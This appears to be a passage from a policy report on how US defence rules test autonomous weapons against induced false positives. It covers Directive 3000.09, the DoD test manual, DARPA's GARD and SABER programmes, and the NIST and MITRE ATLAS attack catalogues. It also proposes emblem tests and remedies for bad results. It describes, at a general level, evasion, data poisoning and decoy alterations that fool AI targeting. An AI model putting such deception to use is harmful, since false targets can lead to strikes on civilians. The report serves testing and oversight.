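The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that select targets. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the directive's latest revision to January 2023. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer text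 may change some details below.

The 2023 text gives testers good reason to examine induced false positives. It requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", and its definition of failure includes failures caused by spoofing and decoys. It also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior officials must verify that its design and the plan for its use account for "risks to non-targets".

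However, the directive doesn't mention false positives, set a maximum error rate or require a system to recognise protected emblems such as the red cross. Programmes are to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which they set themselves. Some weapons are also exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised ones that defend a base against sudden attack by engaging materiel targets such as missiles. That exemption would probably cover a system like Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, although the weapon would still have to be tested.

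The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it is less clear how far it applies to software such as Maven. CSIS notes that treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system would require a new definition.

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives more detailed instructions. It requires testers to try evasion and data poisoning, withhold an independent set of test data from the developers, and evaluate how people and the system work together. These requirements cover most of what a test for false targets needs.

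The manual defines evasion broadly, as any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into bypassing its function or giving inaccurate results. Painting a bus to look like a launcher and hiding a tank both fit that definition, so testers could test only hidden tanks and still say they had tested evasion. The manual mentions false positives in its glossary definition of precision, but its procedures don't mention them or protected emblems.

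The manual requires a test strategy to include precision, but precision depends on the share of real targets in the test data. Sensor A's precision is about 8 percent in a region with few launchers, but it would be about 99 percent on a test set that is half launchers. A programme could report the second figure honestly and still lead a commander to believe that nearly all of the sensor's detections in that region are launchers.

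The manual also excludes generative AI for now, on the grounds that test procedures are not yet mature, so it would not cover the kind of chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear parts on a Chinese ship. The Department of Defense (2025) has since issued a separate guidebook on testing autonomous systems, which also discusses Directive 3000.09.

#### Research programmes and catalogues of attacks

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two relevant programmes. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) developed defences and public tools for testing models against attack. SABER, its informal successor, aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI systems the way an enemy would. Both the tools and the team could be used to test whether an attack can make a system report false targets, but these are research programmes and don't set the standard a weapon must meet.

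The attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, includes under evasion both attacks that hide something and attacks that push an input into a class the attacker has chosen. An entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, comes closer to the problem. It describes flooding a system with junk data to produce extra detections and waste analysts' time. This matches the agnostic false positive, but not an attack that causes a strike on a bus or a friendly tank. Neither reference work imposes requirements on a weapons programme.

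A requirement for emblems would be fairly easy to write. Testers could show the system ambulances with and without a red cross, alter some of them, and record how often it reports each as a target. The result would depend heavily on the sensor. A one-metre cross is only about three pixels wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, so a programme might have to report that its system can't detect emblems at all. Commanders would then know they need another way to find the hospitals.

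### What to do with a bad result

A programme should set the highest acceptable rate of induced false positives before testing begins, because a deadline or a large budget can make almost any rate look tolerable afterwards. The limit should reflect how many times an attacker could try, since even a 1 percent success rate produces many false positives over enough attempts.

Restricting use is often the mildest remedy, and a detailed test can show what to restrict. If the system mistakes altered bags for rifles only within 50 metres, the deployer could switch off automatic fire within that range or keep the gun out of towns. If only one label produces false positives, the deployer could remove it from the target class. People may forget restrictions under pressure, so building them into the software is better than printing them in a manual.

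The deployer can also change the fusion rule, for example by requiring both sensors to agree before a strike, but the system will then miss more real launchers. The testers then have to attack the new rule with alterations designed to fool both sensors, because a deceiver will do the same. If the developers retrain the model, the second test should include kinds of alteration they have never seen, because a model that has learned to ignore the patterns from the first test may still misclassify new ones.

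Repairs may take much longer than a software update. Zhang and colleagues allow days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and weeks to train personnel. The directive requires programmes to show before fielding that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires a new senior review if a modified weapon faces enemy countermeasures substantially different from those covered by the earlier review.

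Withholding the system is the right response when the possible harm is severe and no restriction or second sensor reliably prevents it. If a weapon needs senior approval and doesn't get it, the Department of Defense directive's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Recent policy favours faster approval. A memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Two days later, another memo set up Project Agincourt to develop a way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous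 Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The argument about delay has some force, because a base that waits a year for a perfectly tested system may lose soldiers to drones in the meantime. The counter-drone memo allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Such approvals could be a sensible compromise if their conditions address the failures found in testing. For example, a system that mistakes altered light aircraft for drones might be acceptable at a remote outpost but not beside an airport.

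A small test can wrongly suggest that the risk is low. Fifteen trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 18 percent, but an official in a hurry may notice only that there were no failures. The memo also tells officials to reuse test results from other services, and it bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when the conditions are the same. But a deceiver can discover a new alteration without anyone changing the system, so officials should treat the discovery as a material change and test again.
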